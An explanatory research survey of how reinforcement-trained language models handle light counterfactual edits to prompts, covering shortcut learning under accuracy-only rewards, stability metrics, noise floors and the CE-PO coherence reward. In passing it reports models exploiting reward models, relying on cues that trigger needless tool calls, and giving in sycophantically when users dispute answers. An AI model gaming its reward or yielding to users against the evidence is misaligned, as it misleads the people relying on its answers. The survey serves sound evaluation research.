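# Robustness of reinforcement-trained language models to light counterfactual edits of their inputs

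## What a light counterfactual edit is, and what an accuracy-only reward teaches

A language model is robust to light counterfactual edits if a small change to a question changes its answer only when the correct answer also changes. Researchers took up this robustness as a question of its own after developers began to train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, because the usual reward in that training depends only on the final answer. *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which uses the phrase "light counterfactual edits", claims that models trained this way often reach correct-looking answers through shortcuts and do worse when the causes in a prompt are changed slightly.

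### One story and three edits

Take a two-sentence story and ask of it: where does Ana think the keys are?

| Version | Story | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ana puts her keys in the drawer and leaves the room. Ben moves the keys to the basket. | The drawer |
| Answer-preserving edit | Ana puts her keys in the drawer and leaves the room. Carl moves the keys to the basket. | The drawer |
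| Answer-changing edit | Ana puts her keys in the drawer and stays to watch. Ben moves the keys to the basket. | The basket |
| Premise-deleting edit | Ana puts her keys away and leaves the room. Ben moves the keys to the basket. | The story does not give enough information |

Each of the lower three rows is a light counterfactual edit, a small, deliberate change to a prompt where the editor knows in advance how the change will affect the right answer. "Light" describes how much text changes. Letting Ana stay replaces three words and changes the right answer from one place to the other, but it is as light as a three-word edit that leaves the answer unchanged. Retelling the whole story in new sentences would not be a light edit, even though the answer would stay the same.

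Whether an edit changes the answer depends on the question as well as on the words edited. If the question were "Where are the keys?", the same edit would preserve the answer, because the keys are in the basket whether Ana stays or leaves.

Light counterfactual edits differ from counterfactual questions, model edits and optimized adversarial strings. A counterfactual question, such as "Where would Ana think the keys were if she had stayed?", requires the model to set a stated fact aside and imagine another. An edited prompt presents the new version as plain fact. The model need not be given the original, because only the experimenter compares the two. Model editing changes a model's weights, for instance to make it name the wrong capital for a country, and leaves the prompt alone. Optimized adversarial strings do change the prompt, but an algorithm finds them by trying characters until one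 particular model fails, whereas a person replaces Ben with Carl without targeting a particular model.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to make negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative. Workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. A training set with these rewrites added is called counterfactually augmented data. The paper uses ideas from causality to define the "spurious" patterns that models are said to rely on. A feature is spurious if changing it would not affect whether the label applies. For example, simple classifiers gave the word "horror" a heavy negative weight, but workers left it alone when they made negative reviews positive.

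A classifier that relies on such words should do badly on the rewritten reviews. A small neural network trained on about 1,700 original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of the original test reviews but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones, where chance is 50%. The accuracy of BERT, a model already trained on a lot of other text, fell much less, from 87.4% to 82.2%. Kaushik and colleagues also collected edits for a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In an early example of an edit that deletes part of the premise, a worker cut the words placing a girl's tennis ball in her left pocket. The premise no longer implied that the ball was in her pocket, so the correct label became "neutral".

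That work was mostly about training data, whereas *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) is about tests. A contrast set is a group of inputs close to one test item, usually with a different correct label. A text counts as close if its distance from the original is below some small bound, whatever its label, though in practice experts judged the distance. In one of the paper's ten datasets, an edit changes "chow dogs" to "cats" in the description of a pair of photographs, which makes a true description false. Models scored lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests, in some cases by up to 25%.

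Gardner and colleagues attribute such failures to gaps in the data. In one widely used collection, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in examples where the second sentence follows from the first. A model can therefore rule out that label whenever it sees the word "cat", and a test drawn from the same collection will not reveal the problem. They also caution that passing a contrast set is only weak evidence that a model draws the line between answers correctly, since nobody can write out every nearby input, although failing one does show that the line is in the wrong place.

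*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact definition for answer-preserving edits. Suppose Z is something that should not influence a prediction, such as the cuisine in a restaurant review, and X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had the value z, with all else fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. A light edit is "counterfactual" in the same sense, because the edited text is what we would have seen in a case that did not occur. The analyst decides which features should not matter, and the choice depends on the task. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should change a prediction of the reviewer's mood but, in an example from Veitch and colleagues, should not change a prediction of how helpful other shoppers find the review.

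Invariance is only part of what we want from a model, since a program that answers "the drawer" to every prompt is perfectly invariant. Wang and colleagues therefore require that relevant edits produce appropriate changes downstream and that irrelevant edits produce none.

### How the training works

Most experiments on this question compare a model before and after some training, or compare two ways of training it.

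In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply prompts with target outputs, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those outputs more probable. Reinforcement learning instead uses outputs sampled from the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes both methods with one formula, in which a coefficient scales the update that makes each token of an output more probable. Under SFT the coefficient is always 1. Under reinforcement learning it depends on the reward and can be negative, so the model also learns from its bad outputs by making them less probable.

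Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the usual reward model, a second network that scores responses, with an automatic check that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to format, which required the model to put its rationale, the reasoning text before the answer, between set tags. The developers deliberately left the content of the rationale unscored, because they had found that models learn to exploit neural reward models in large-scale training and because they thought that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would discover. An accuracy-only reward is a reward of this kind, given for the final answer with at most a bonus for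 format.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, is one procedure for turning rewards into changes of the weights. It works with other rewards too, and *Tulu 3* ran RLVR with an older procedure. For each prompt the model samples a group of responses, 16 in the case of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each response then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

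Suppose the model answers the original question about Ana four times, three times with "the drawer" and once with "the basket". The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) ÷ 0.43, or about +0.58, and the wrong one has (0 − 0.75) ÷ 0.43, or about −1.73. (*OR Else* (2026) notes that conventions for the standard deviation differ. Dividing the squared deviations by three instead of four would give +0.5 and −1.5.) The update makes the three correct responses more probable and the wrong one less so, within limits on the size of one step. If all four responses are correct, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update through this term. A format bonus that all four earn also cancels out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard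 deviation makes advantages large when nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong, which is why the single error above has such a large negative advantage.

Two features of this calculation matter for edits. First, the whole response shares a single advantage, so a rationale that tracks who saw what and one that picks the first place in the story get the same advantage if both end in "the drawer". Second, each group contains responses to only one prompt. If the version in which Ana stays is also in the training set, it has its own group, with its own mean. GRPO never compares responses across the two prompts, so it does not directly penalize giving the same answer to both. The two prompts affect each other only because their updates change the same weights.

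### When accuracy alone is enough

An accuracy-only reward need not leave a model brittle. If the training data include edited prompts with their correct answers, a model that ignores the edits loses reward on those prompts. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. Whether the model becomes brittle depends on whether the data contain enough prompts on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer.

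Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 stories like Ana's, each with two hiding places. In 95% of them, the character leaves before the move, so the right answer is the place the story names first. In the other 5%, she stays and the right answer is the second place. The model can always answer with the first place, which is right for 95% of the stories. It can also work out what the character saw, but it sometimes makes mistakes and gets 93% of each kind of story right. The average reward is then 0.95 for the shortcut and 0.93 for the reasoning. Training that maximizes reward should push the model towards the shortcut, and this would look like an improvement on a test set with the same mixture of stories.

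The same thing happens in GRPO. Suppose each group has two responses, one that uses the shortcut and one that reasons. Of the 10,000 stories, the update favours the shortcut on the 665 where only the shortcut is right (0.95 × 0.07), and favours reasoning on the 465 where only the reasoning is right (0.05 × 0.93). On the remaining 8,870, both responses are right or both are wrong, so the advantages are zero and the update favours neither.

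Suppose the developer now adds one edited item for every original, with leaving and staying swapped. The shortcut is right on exactly one item in each pair, so its accuracy is 95% on the originals, 5% on the edits and 50% overall. The reasoning stays at 93%. Out of every 10,000 prompts, the reward now favours the shortcut on 350 and the reasoning on 4,650. This reverses the earlier preference, although the reward itself is unchanged and has no term for stability.

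Far fewer edits would be enough. If a share f of the training items are edits of this kind, the shortcut is right on 0.95 − 0.90f of the items, which drops below 0.93 once f passes one in 45. The edits must break the cue, however. Adding ten thousand copies with Carl in place of Ben would leave the accuracies at 95% and 93%. It also matters which causes of the label the edits cover. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) shows in a toy model that training on edits to only some of the real causes can be worse than training on no edits.

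The example also depends on its starting numbers. If the reasoning had been right on 97% of the stories, it would have earned more reward than the shortcut even without edits. GRPO can also strengthen only responses that the model already samples, so it cannot reinforce working out who saw what if the starting model never does so. The argument shows which direction reward pushes a model, but only experiments can measure how far a real model moves.

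Evidence for the reversal exists outside reinforcement learning. When Kaushik and colleagues trained their small network on original and rewritten reviews together, its accuracy on rewritten reviews rose from 55.7% to 92.0%, and its accuracy on originals was about 82%. The same network trained on an equal number of reviews, all of them originals, reached only 59.6% on the rewritten ones, so the extra volume of data does not explain the gain.

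Shortcuts as good as the invented one occur in real data. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined datasets of stories that call for theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe or want. One of them, Hi-ToM, includes questions with up to four layers of belief, such as where A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks an object is. Answering with the object's location when the outermost character (here A) leaves is correct on 95% of the dataset and on 99% of the questions with three or four layers. A model they trained on Hi-ToM scored above 95% on those deep questions but 89.5% on the shallow ones, whereas a model that reasoned through each layer would be expected to do better on the shallow ones. Its rationales were also incoherent.

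They then compared training methods on ExploreToM, another dataset in which they found shortcuts, using Hi-ToM as the outside test. On ExploreToM, the score of a model with 7 billion parameters rose from 62.0% to 95.8% under SFT and to 94.3% under RLVR with a written rationale. On Hi-ToM, its score fell from 43.6% to 34.2% under SFT and 35.3% under RLVR. Because both methods lowered the Hi-ToM score, Zhong and colleagues blame the data and not the kind of training, as we would expect from the argument above. However, a simple rule nearly solves Hi-ToM, so although the fall shows that what the models learned on ExploreToM did not carry over, it is weaker evidence that they lost an ability to reason.

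Some shortcuts do not reduce the reward in training. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train agents, models that can call outside tools, on 500 factual questions suited to web search and 500 mathematics problems suited to running Python code. They put a line naming a web index before every factual question but before none of the mathematics problems. After training, they added the line to school mathematics problems, an edit that left the correct answers unchanged. With the line, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of the problems and had an accuracy of 83.0%. Without it, the figures were 0.9% and 84.4%. An agent can run a useless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so a reward based only on the final answer does not penalize the search. Other cues can do more harm, and an instruction about the format of the answer lowered accuracy on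 the same problems by almost 12 points.

In that training set, the line always appeared when a search was needed and never otherwise, so no prompt could show whether the line or the question had prompted the search. But this perfect pairing was not enough to make a cue trigger tool use. When Yang and colleagues instead attached cues suggesting Python to the mathematics problems, the agents ran hardly any additional code on factual questions. The agents' accuracy had barely improved on the mathematics during training, but had risen from about 45% to about 75% on the factual questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that a cue triggers tool use only where the model has learned to use the tool well, though they tested this with only 30 training steps on 1,000 examples.

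## How answer stability under edits is measured

The line naming a web index lowered the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' agents on school mathematics problems by only 1.4 points, but a difference between two averages does not show how many answers changed. Among 1,000 problems, accuracy would fall by the same amount if 14 correct answers became wrong, or if 114 became wrong while 100 wrong answers became correct. To tell these cases apart, experimenters have to score each original and its edit as a pair.

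### Four measures of stability

Suppose that a model answers 200 yes/no questions and one edited version of each:

| | Edit correct | Edit wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original correct | 146 | 24 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 20 |

Its accuracy is 85% on the originals (a = 0.85) and 78% on the edits (c = 0.78).

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | a − c | 7 points |
| Flip rate | pairs with two different answers ÷ all pairs | 17% or 83% |
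| Pair accuracy | pairs with both answers correct ÷ all pairs | 146 ÷ 200 = 73% |
| Conditional flip consistency (answer-changing edits only) | pairs with both answers correct ÷ pairs with the original correct | 146 ÷ 170 = 86% |

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model's two answers differ. Both the rate and its ideal value depend on whether the edits change the right answer. If they preserve it, the model's answers differ in the 34 of 200 pairs where it is right once and wrong once, so the flip rate is 17% and the ideal is 0%. If they change it, the answers differ in the 146 pairs where the model is right both times and the 20 where it is wrong both times, so the flip rate is 83% and the ideal is 100%.

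With more than two possible answers, the four counts no longer determine the flip rate, because a model can change one wrong answer to another. In a test on health questions, *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8 points of accuracy under one type of edit and Qwen2.5-7B lost 6, although each changed about 19.5% of its answers. The paper infers that Qwen more often switched between wrong answers. But the figures would also fit if Qwen had corrected more of its mistakes, and only the counts for each kind of pair could show which explanation is right. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) raises the same problem for conversations in which a user disputes an answer, since the flip rate alone doesn't distinguish models that correct themselves from models that give in.

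Accuracy also limits the flip rate. On an answer-preserving edit, a model can change its answer only if at least one of its two answers is wrong, so the flip rate cannot exceed (1 − a) + (1 − c), or 37% in the example. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) uses a similar ceiling for multiple-choice questions with reordered options. Flip rates there were strongly negatively correlated with accuracy, even where the ceiling imposed no limit (rank correlation −0.88). A model that flips less after training may therefore just be more accurate, with no change in how it handles edits.

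### Why one kind of edit is not enough

A test that uses only one kind of edit can give a perfect score to a model that fails every example of the other kind. If a model answers every original correctly and repeats its answer after any edit, it has no accuracy drop, no flips and 100% pair accuracy on answer-preserving edits, but its pair accuracy and conditional flip consistency are both zero on answer-changing edits. If such a model instead reversed its answer to a yes/no question whenever any word changed, it would have the opposite results.

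A model that ignores edits repeats its original answer, so it can be right after an answer-changing edit only if it got the original wrong. On yes/no questions, such a model with 85% accuracy on the originals scores 15% on answer-changing edits. Its pair accuracy, which requires both answers to be correct, is still zero.

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested models on 50 programming problems with two kinds of edit. After heavy deletion from the prompt, with the original function names left in place, the models' code still passed the original tests in about 85% of cases. When the edit swapped a decisive word, such as "max" for "min", the code still passed those tests in 46% of cases, meaning the models had solved the old problem. Ismailov and Asanova count the other 54% as having adapted because they failed the old tests. That is generous, since failing the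 old tests does not show that the code solves the new problem, and the models had failed roughly 8–15% of the problems before any edit.

Premise-deleting edits need separate measures because the right response is to decline to answer. *AnchorPrompt* (2026), which tests models on questions about sound recordings, measures how often a model still picks an answer after masking or noise has destroyed the evidence. It also measures how often the model declines to answer when the recording is intact. This second rate and accuracy are both needed because a model that declined every question would score perfectly on the first measure.

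### What two averages reveal about pairs

Many papers publish only a and c. These averages narrow down the pair accuracy without fixing it. Take 100 pairs with a = 0.90 and c = 0.80, so that the model misses 10 originals and 20 edits. If the 10 missed originals all belong to pairs in which the model also misses the edit, it is right on both versions in 80 pairs. If none of them do, 30 pairs contain an error and 70 are free of errors. In general,

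max(0, a + c − 1) ≤ pair accuracy ≤ min(a, c)

Dividing by a gives the range for conditional flip consistency, here from 0.70 ÷ 0.90 = 0.78 to 0.80 ÷ 0.90 = 0.89. Zhong and colleagues publish the lower end of this range, (a + c − 1) ÷ a, for stories with one decisive word changed. Ranking models by this lower bound can misorder them, because the model in the example could have a consistency of 0.89 while a model with a lower bound of 0.82 has a consistency of only 0.82.

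Counting the pairs removes this uncertainty, but the denominator of conditional flip consistency still depends on which originals each model answers correctly. If training enables a model to solve harder originals, the edits of those originals count for the trained model but not for the starting model. A fairer comparison would use only the originals that both models answer correctly.

An average gap and a count of pairs can give quite different impressions of the same training. In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to solve school mathematics problems by writing short programs. They tested it on 1,121 problems from the GSM8K collection, with about six renumbered versions of each. The accuracy gap between the originals and the new versions barely changed, from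 14.4 points before training to 13.7 after, and they conclude that the model had become consistent without becoming correct.

Yet the number of problems the model solved in the original but missed in at least one new version fell from 431 to 212. Since accuracy on the originals rose from 83.6% to 88.2%, the number solved in every version must have risen from about 506 to about 777. The comparison is rough, because the error counts allow for rounding to whole numbers and the gap does not. Zhou and colleagues' conclusion fits the remaining failures better. Of the problems whose originals it missed, the model solved at least one new version of 91% before training and 66% afterwards.

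### The noise floor

A language model usually samples its answer, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so it may give different answers to the same question. If it answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" otherwise, the chance that two independent answers disagree is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. An experimenter who compared answers before and after changing the name Ben to Carl would therefore record a flip rate of about 32% even if the change had no effect. This rate of self-disagreement is the noise floor, which for a yes/no question equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes".

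In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the instability floor of a model that makes clinical decisions, which is how often its decisions differ between runs on the same input. They ran the model ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases, and its decisions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution about controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

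The floor, which is how often two answers to the same unedited prompt differ, has to be estimated from repeated answers to each prompt, because calculating it from the overall average can give the wrong value. If a model answers "yes" with probability 1 on half of the prompts and 0.6 on the rest, its average probability is 0.8. That average implies a floor of 32%, but the actual floor is 24%.

A real effect adds surprisingly little to the flip rate. If an edit moves the probability of "yes" from p to q, then, as Bellibatlu and colleagues show,

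expected flip rate = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)²

The expected flip rate is the average of the floors for the original and edited prompts, plus the square of the edit's effect on the probability. An edit that lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.7 adds only 0.01 to an average floor of 0.37. An edit that raises it from 0.8 to 0.9 gives an expected flip rate of 0.26, which is below the 0.32 expected from asking the original question twice. A flip rate at or below the floor therefore does not prove that an edit had no effect.

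Training can also change the floor. If it raises the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.95, the floor falls from 32% to 9.5%. The trained model would flip less often simply because it puts more probability on one answer, so each model needs its own floor.

One remedy is greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, though repeated runs can still give different answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that, with greedy decoding, three of the four models they ran locally always gave the same answer to a repeated input, but a model on a remote service did not.

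Greedy decoding also turns a probability into a single answer. A fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49 then counts as a flip, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 goes unrecorded. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) favours greedy decoding because averaging over samples can mask abrupt changes in a model's answer. But a change may look abrupt only because the model was close to a tie. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found that the effect of a mildly worded opposing opinion on flips was about 40 points larger on questions near a tie than on questions where the model was certain. When a model writes a long rationale, greedy decoding also follows only one of many possible rationales, which may not end in the model's most frequent answer.

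Repeated sampling can measure how an edit changes the probability of a correct answer. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put strings of made-up words before exam questions. They sampled 20 answers to each question with the strings and 20 without. The strings were usually about 10,000 tokens long, far longer than a light edit, but strings of 10 tokens also had an effect. On one set of questions, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 2.1 points overall, but the average change per question, counting rises and falls alike, was 4.6 points, and the worst-affected tenth of the questions lost an average of 26.2 points.

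Some of that change would appear even if the strings had no effect, because random rises and falls both count as changes and so don't cancel out. Zhang and colleagues therefore simulated experiments using the answers to the unedited questions, measured the change in those, and subtracted it to get the figures of 4.6 and 26.2.

The simplest control is to ask the unedited question again. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the sentiment of 200 sentences from film reviews on a numbered scale. Reversing the numbers changed between 9.5% and 21% of the ratings, while repeating the same prompt changed between 0% and 16%. For six of the models, reversal changed significantly more ratings than repetition. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* found that reordering the options changed a closed model's answer about as often as repeating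 the question with the options in their original order.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues found significant flip rates in all ten models under greedy decoding. They attribute every flip to the edit because greedy decoding is deterministic. However, they used the models through a remote service, and Bellibatlu and colleagues' result suggests that repeating the prompt would still have been worthwhile there.

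Rationales may affect noise and sensitivity to edits differently. In the sentiment experiment, the four models without a significant difference also wrote the most hidden text before answering, and three of them disagreed with themselves most often. Wang, Zhou and colleagues warn that this does not establish a cause. After subtracting noise, Zhang and colleagues found that asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its average change per question from 4.3 to 1.3 points. Reinforcement learning can change how much a model writes before it answers, so added noise could raise the raw flip rate even if the edits had less effect.

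### A paired significance test

In the table of 200 pairs, 24 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. McNemar's test uses only these 34 pairs. If the edits had no overall effect on correctness, a change in either direction would be equally likely and we would expect about 17 of each. The test statistic is

(24 − 10)² ÷ (24 + 10) = 196 ÷ 34 ≈ 5.8

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016. In other words, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time.

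This version of the test relies on an approximation. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common correction that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring. Here, that gives 169 ÷ 34 ≈ 5.0 and a p-value of about 0.026. When few pairs change, computing the binomial probability exactly is safer, as *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) does. The exact p-value here is 0.024.

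If we treated the originals and edits as separate sets of 200 questions, the same 7-point drop would have a p-value of about 0.07. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because the two versions of a question tend to be similarly hard, so differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel.

McNemar's test remains valid when answers are sampled randomly, because noise alone is as likely to turn a right answer wrong as a wrong answer right. But the test can miss effects that cancel out. If 24 answers had changed in each direction, the statistic would be zero even if the edits had caused all of the changes.

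Averaging many sampled answers per question makes a paired comparison even more sensitive. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from drawing different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging reduces only the prediction noise. For a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable difference between two models is 11 points with an unpaired comparison, 8 points with a paired one, and 2 to 4 points with a paired comparison of averaged answers.

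Separate test results for each model can be misleading when used to compare models. In the sentiment experiment, reversing the numbers raised the flip rate of GPT-5.4 from 5% to 10% and that of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 16% to 21%. Both rates rose by 5 points, but the rise was significant for GPT-5.4 (p = 0.022) and not for DeepSeek (p = 0.067). To claim that training changed a model's stability, an experimenter has to test directly whether the two models' stability dropped by different amounts.

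### Errors in the edits

An edited problem measures stability only if its answer key is correct. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the key is wrong for about 8% of GSM8K problems with changed numbers, and for 17% of those from MATH, a harder collection. An 8% error rate would make a model that answered every original and edited problem correctly appear to drop 8 points. Zhou and colleagues report that removing the faulty problems changed their results only modestly.

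Errors in the answer key for the edits are especially misleading when we compare a model before and after training. Suppose the starting model is right on 50% of both originals and edits, and the trained model on 95% of both, so the edits affect neither model's accuracy. If 8% of the key for the edits is wrong, and the models' wrong answers never happen to match it, the measured drop is 4 points for the starting model and 7.6 for the trained one. The trained model would look more sensitive to edits only because it was right more often.

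Sometimes the new answer is ambiguous rather than wrong. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 find the decisive words in a story, rewrite them and validate the results. They traced most of their reinforcement-trained model's remaining errors to edits that had left the answer ambiguous, and its performance drop shrank when they removed those pairs. This is a good reason to check the edits, but a comparison between models would be fair only if the same pairs were removed for every model and chosen without looking at which model had failed.

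An edit can also change how hard a question is. In the original story about the keys, Ana leaves and ends up with a false belief, so the model has to separate what she believes from what is true. If the edit makes her stay, her belief matches the facts, and a model can answer by naming where the keys are. A model with a poor grasp of belief might therefore do better on the edits than on the originals. It would balance this to start half of the pairs from stories in which she stays and edit them so that she leaves.

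Changing numbers can cause similar trouble. A calculation may now result in a fraction of a book, for example, so the model has to round, which the original question didn't require. Zhou and colleagues caution that the intended method for a competition problem often depends on its particular numbers, so changing them can turn it into a different task.

Automatic scoring also introduces errors. Zhang and colleagues used a small language model to grade all the answers, and if such a grader is inconsistent, it can give equivalent answers different grades. Grading the repeated answers to unedited questions in the same way includes this inconsistency in the noise floor. Scoring programs must also extract the answer from the response. If an edit makes a model more likely to break the required format, counting unreadable responses as wrong increases the accuracy drop, while excluding them may hide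 a real effect.

### Comparisons that isolate the reward

If a reinforcement-trained model is less accurate on edited inputs than on the originals, the reward may not be the cause, because the starting model may have had the same drop. Comparing the two models' drops is also not enough. Suppose training raises accuracy from 60% to 90% on the originals and from 55% to 80% on the edits. The drop doubles from 5 to 10 points, even though the model answers far more of the edits correctly. Pair accuracy must have risen, since it was at most 55% before training and is at least 70% after it. Conditional flip consistency could have risen or fallen, because it was between 0.25 and 0.92 before training and is between 0.78 and 0.89 after it.

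Any change in stability from the starting model could come from the training data, so experimenters also need an SFT model trained on the same prompts. The SFT and reinforcement-trained models usually differ in other ways too. For example, the SFT model of Zhong and colleagues learned to output only the answer, while their main reinforcement-trained model wrote a rationale first. They argue that the comparison is fair because both methods use only the correct answers as supervision, but a difference in stability could still come from the rationale rather than the training method. Zhong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model that doesn't write a rationale, which is a closer match for the SFT model.

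Even with matching outputs, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) differs from reinforcement learning in more than the reward, because it learns from supplied outputs instead of the model's own samples. To attribute instability to the accuracy-only reward, a study needs a second reinforcement learning run with a different reward but the same starting model, prompts, algorithm and number of steps. If the second run also adds edited prompts to the training set, those prompts could explain any improvement in stability.

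Commercial models rarely allow such comparisons. Ismailov and Asanova compared models advertised for reasoning with ordinary models from the same companies, and found that the reasoning models were no better at adapting to a changed word. The models in each pair may differ in many aspects of their training, so we cannot infer from this result what the reward contributed.

Checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, can show when stability changed. Zhang and colleagues followed Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers published its checkpoints, through several training stages that ended with RLVR. Its answers became substantially more sensitive to irrelevant text during SFT, and more sensitive again during training on preferences between pairs of responses. Because both stages came before RLVR, anyone who compared only the first and last models might have wrongly attributed these increases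 to reinforcement learning.

Curves drawn through checkpoints can look more conclusive than they are because, as Wang points out, every point usually comes from the same questions. Even two well-separated curves do not show that the difference would hold on other questions. Averaging over checkpoints can still reduce noise. Wang used 500 software tasks to compare two training runs that began from the same checkpoint. With one answer per task, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

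## Causally enhanced policy optimization: a reward for how the answer depends on the prompt

Wang and colleagues nearly isolated the effect of the reward in their study of causally enhanced policy optimization (CE-PO). They trained the same starting models on the same questions, once with a reward meant to stand for accuracy and once with a reward that also scores how the model's output depends on its input.

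### The claim and the standard behind it

Wang and colleagues claim that reinforcement-trained models often degrade under small causal changes. They base this claim on a standard of coherence along a path from the prompt (Z) through the rationale (X) to the answer (Y). If Ana stays in the room, a coherent model's rationale should reflect that she sees the move, and its answer should change accordingly.

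*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that outcome rewards favour shortcuts. It treats a shortcut as a simpler pattern than the real reasoning and assumes that the usual training procedure favours simple patterns. Under these assumptions, rewarding outcomes favours the shortcut whenever it can substitute for the real cause in the training data. More data of the same kind may not help, because the paper's error bound depends on how varied the examples are in meaning, not on how many there are. The argument fits the invented stories about Ana, where adding ten thousand copies with Carl in place of Ben would have changed nothing. It does not establish how often real training sets allow a shortcut to substitute for the real cause.

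### How the reward works

CE-PO uses derivatives to estimate coherence without editing the facts in a prompt. A language model represents each token by a vector, called its embedding, and derivatives give the effect of a tiny change to an embedding on later parts of the computation. Wang and colleagues use them to measure three sensitivities: the rationale's sensitivity to the prompt, the answer's sensitivity to the rationale, and the answer's direct sensitivity to the prompt.

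Together, these effects form a matrix, the Jacobian, with one entry for each pair of an input number and an output number. For 500 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, there are about 2 million inputs, and with as many outputs the matrix would have about 4 trillion entries. Wang and colleagues compute only its products with chosen vectors, without writing out the matrix, which takes one forward pass and two backward passes through the model. They report that computing the reward for a response takes about two seconds on one A100 GPU with an 8-billion-parameter model.

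Some of the sensitivity will have nothing to do with meaning. A model may respond to the length of a prompt, for instance, or to the mere presence of a common word. To find such effects, Wang and colleagues shuffle the tokens four times and compute sensitivities on the scrambled text. They then remove the directions found there from the original sensitivities. If g is a sensitivity vector and c is a vector of length 1 in the direction to be removed, what remains is

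r = g − (g · c)c

With g = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), for example, r = (0, 4).

The next step turns what remains into a score between 0 and 1. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches its inputs along each of several perpendicular directions. The score is the largest squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squares. Singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82. Three equal values give 0.33, and a matrix that responds along a single direction scores 1.

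Finally, a power mean combines the accuracy term a with the three coherence scores s₁, s₂ and s₃:

reward = (0.7aᵖ + 0.1s₁ᵖ + 0.1s₂ᵖ + 0.1s₃ᵖ)^(1/p), with p = 0.2

If a is 0.9 and each coherence score is 0.2, the reward is about 0.60, whereas a plain weighted average would be 0.69. The power mean makes it harder for a high score on one term to compensate for low scores on the others. A lower exponent p makes this harder still, so the same response would earn 0.87 with p = 10 but 0.35 with p = −2.

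The combined reward can replace the ordinary reward in GRPO or in proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is an older procedure that compares each response's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, whereas GRPO compares it with the rewards of a group of responses.

### Whether concentrated sensitivity means a correct response to edits

The score measures how concentrated the sensitivity is, not whether the answer would change correctly. A model that uses the shortcut of naming the first place in the story depends on one feature of the prompt, so its sensitivity could be highly concentrated, but its answer would be wrong when Ana stays. A model that combines who moved the keys, where they went and who was watching might spread its sensitivity over several directions and score lower.

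The ratio also doesn't depend on the overall size of the singular values. Values of 0.003, 0.001 and 0.001 give the same 0.82 as 3, 1 and 1, so an answer that hardly reacts to the prompt can get the same score as one that reacts strongly. The calculation covers only tiny changes to embeddings, while a real edit replaces one token with another whose embedding may be far away, so the model's behaviour near "leaves" may not predict its behaviour at "stays".

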